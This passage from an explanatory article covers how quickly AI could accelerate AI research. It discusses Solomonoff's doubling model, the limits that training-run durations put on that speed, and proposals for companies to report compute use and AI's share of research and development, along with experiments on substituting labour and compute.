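Capability can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. In a model that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then work twice as fast and double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point the speed has doubled infinitely many times. If no doubling could take less than three months, the same process would complete four doublings in three years and nine months and then continue at four a year. Computers would then become 16 times faster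 every year, but the rate of doubling would no longer increase.

Chan and colleagues note that training runs can last three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence of how much this would slow an explosion. A company might avoid some of the wait by improving one model repeatedly with shorter rounds of further training. More efficient training would also shorten the runs, unless the company trained a larger model instead.

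### What companies could measure

AI companies have most of the missing numbers. Cunningham and his co-authors ask the companies to publish how much compute they use to train new models, and how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. They found no public figures for the last of these. They also want direct measures of how much AI contributes, such as its share of technical advances.

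Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to send standardised reports to regulators and outside auditors. Some companies already publish part of this information. Anthropic, for example, reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% in the months to August 2026. But companies choose what to publish and how to define it, so their figures are hard to compare.

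A company could measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute most directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and his co-authors suggest using AI agents in place of staff, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers' answers would probably be too imprecise to help, because doubling one input gives almost the same result at any plausible elasticity. An experiment has to change the amount of labour by a factor of ten or more to distinguish between elasticities, which is much easier with agents than with people.

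Trammell proposes an experiment in which researchers give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The experiment would show at what size the extra agents begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.
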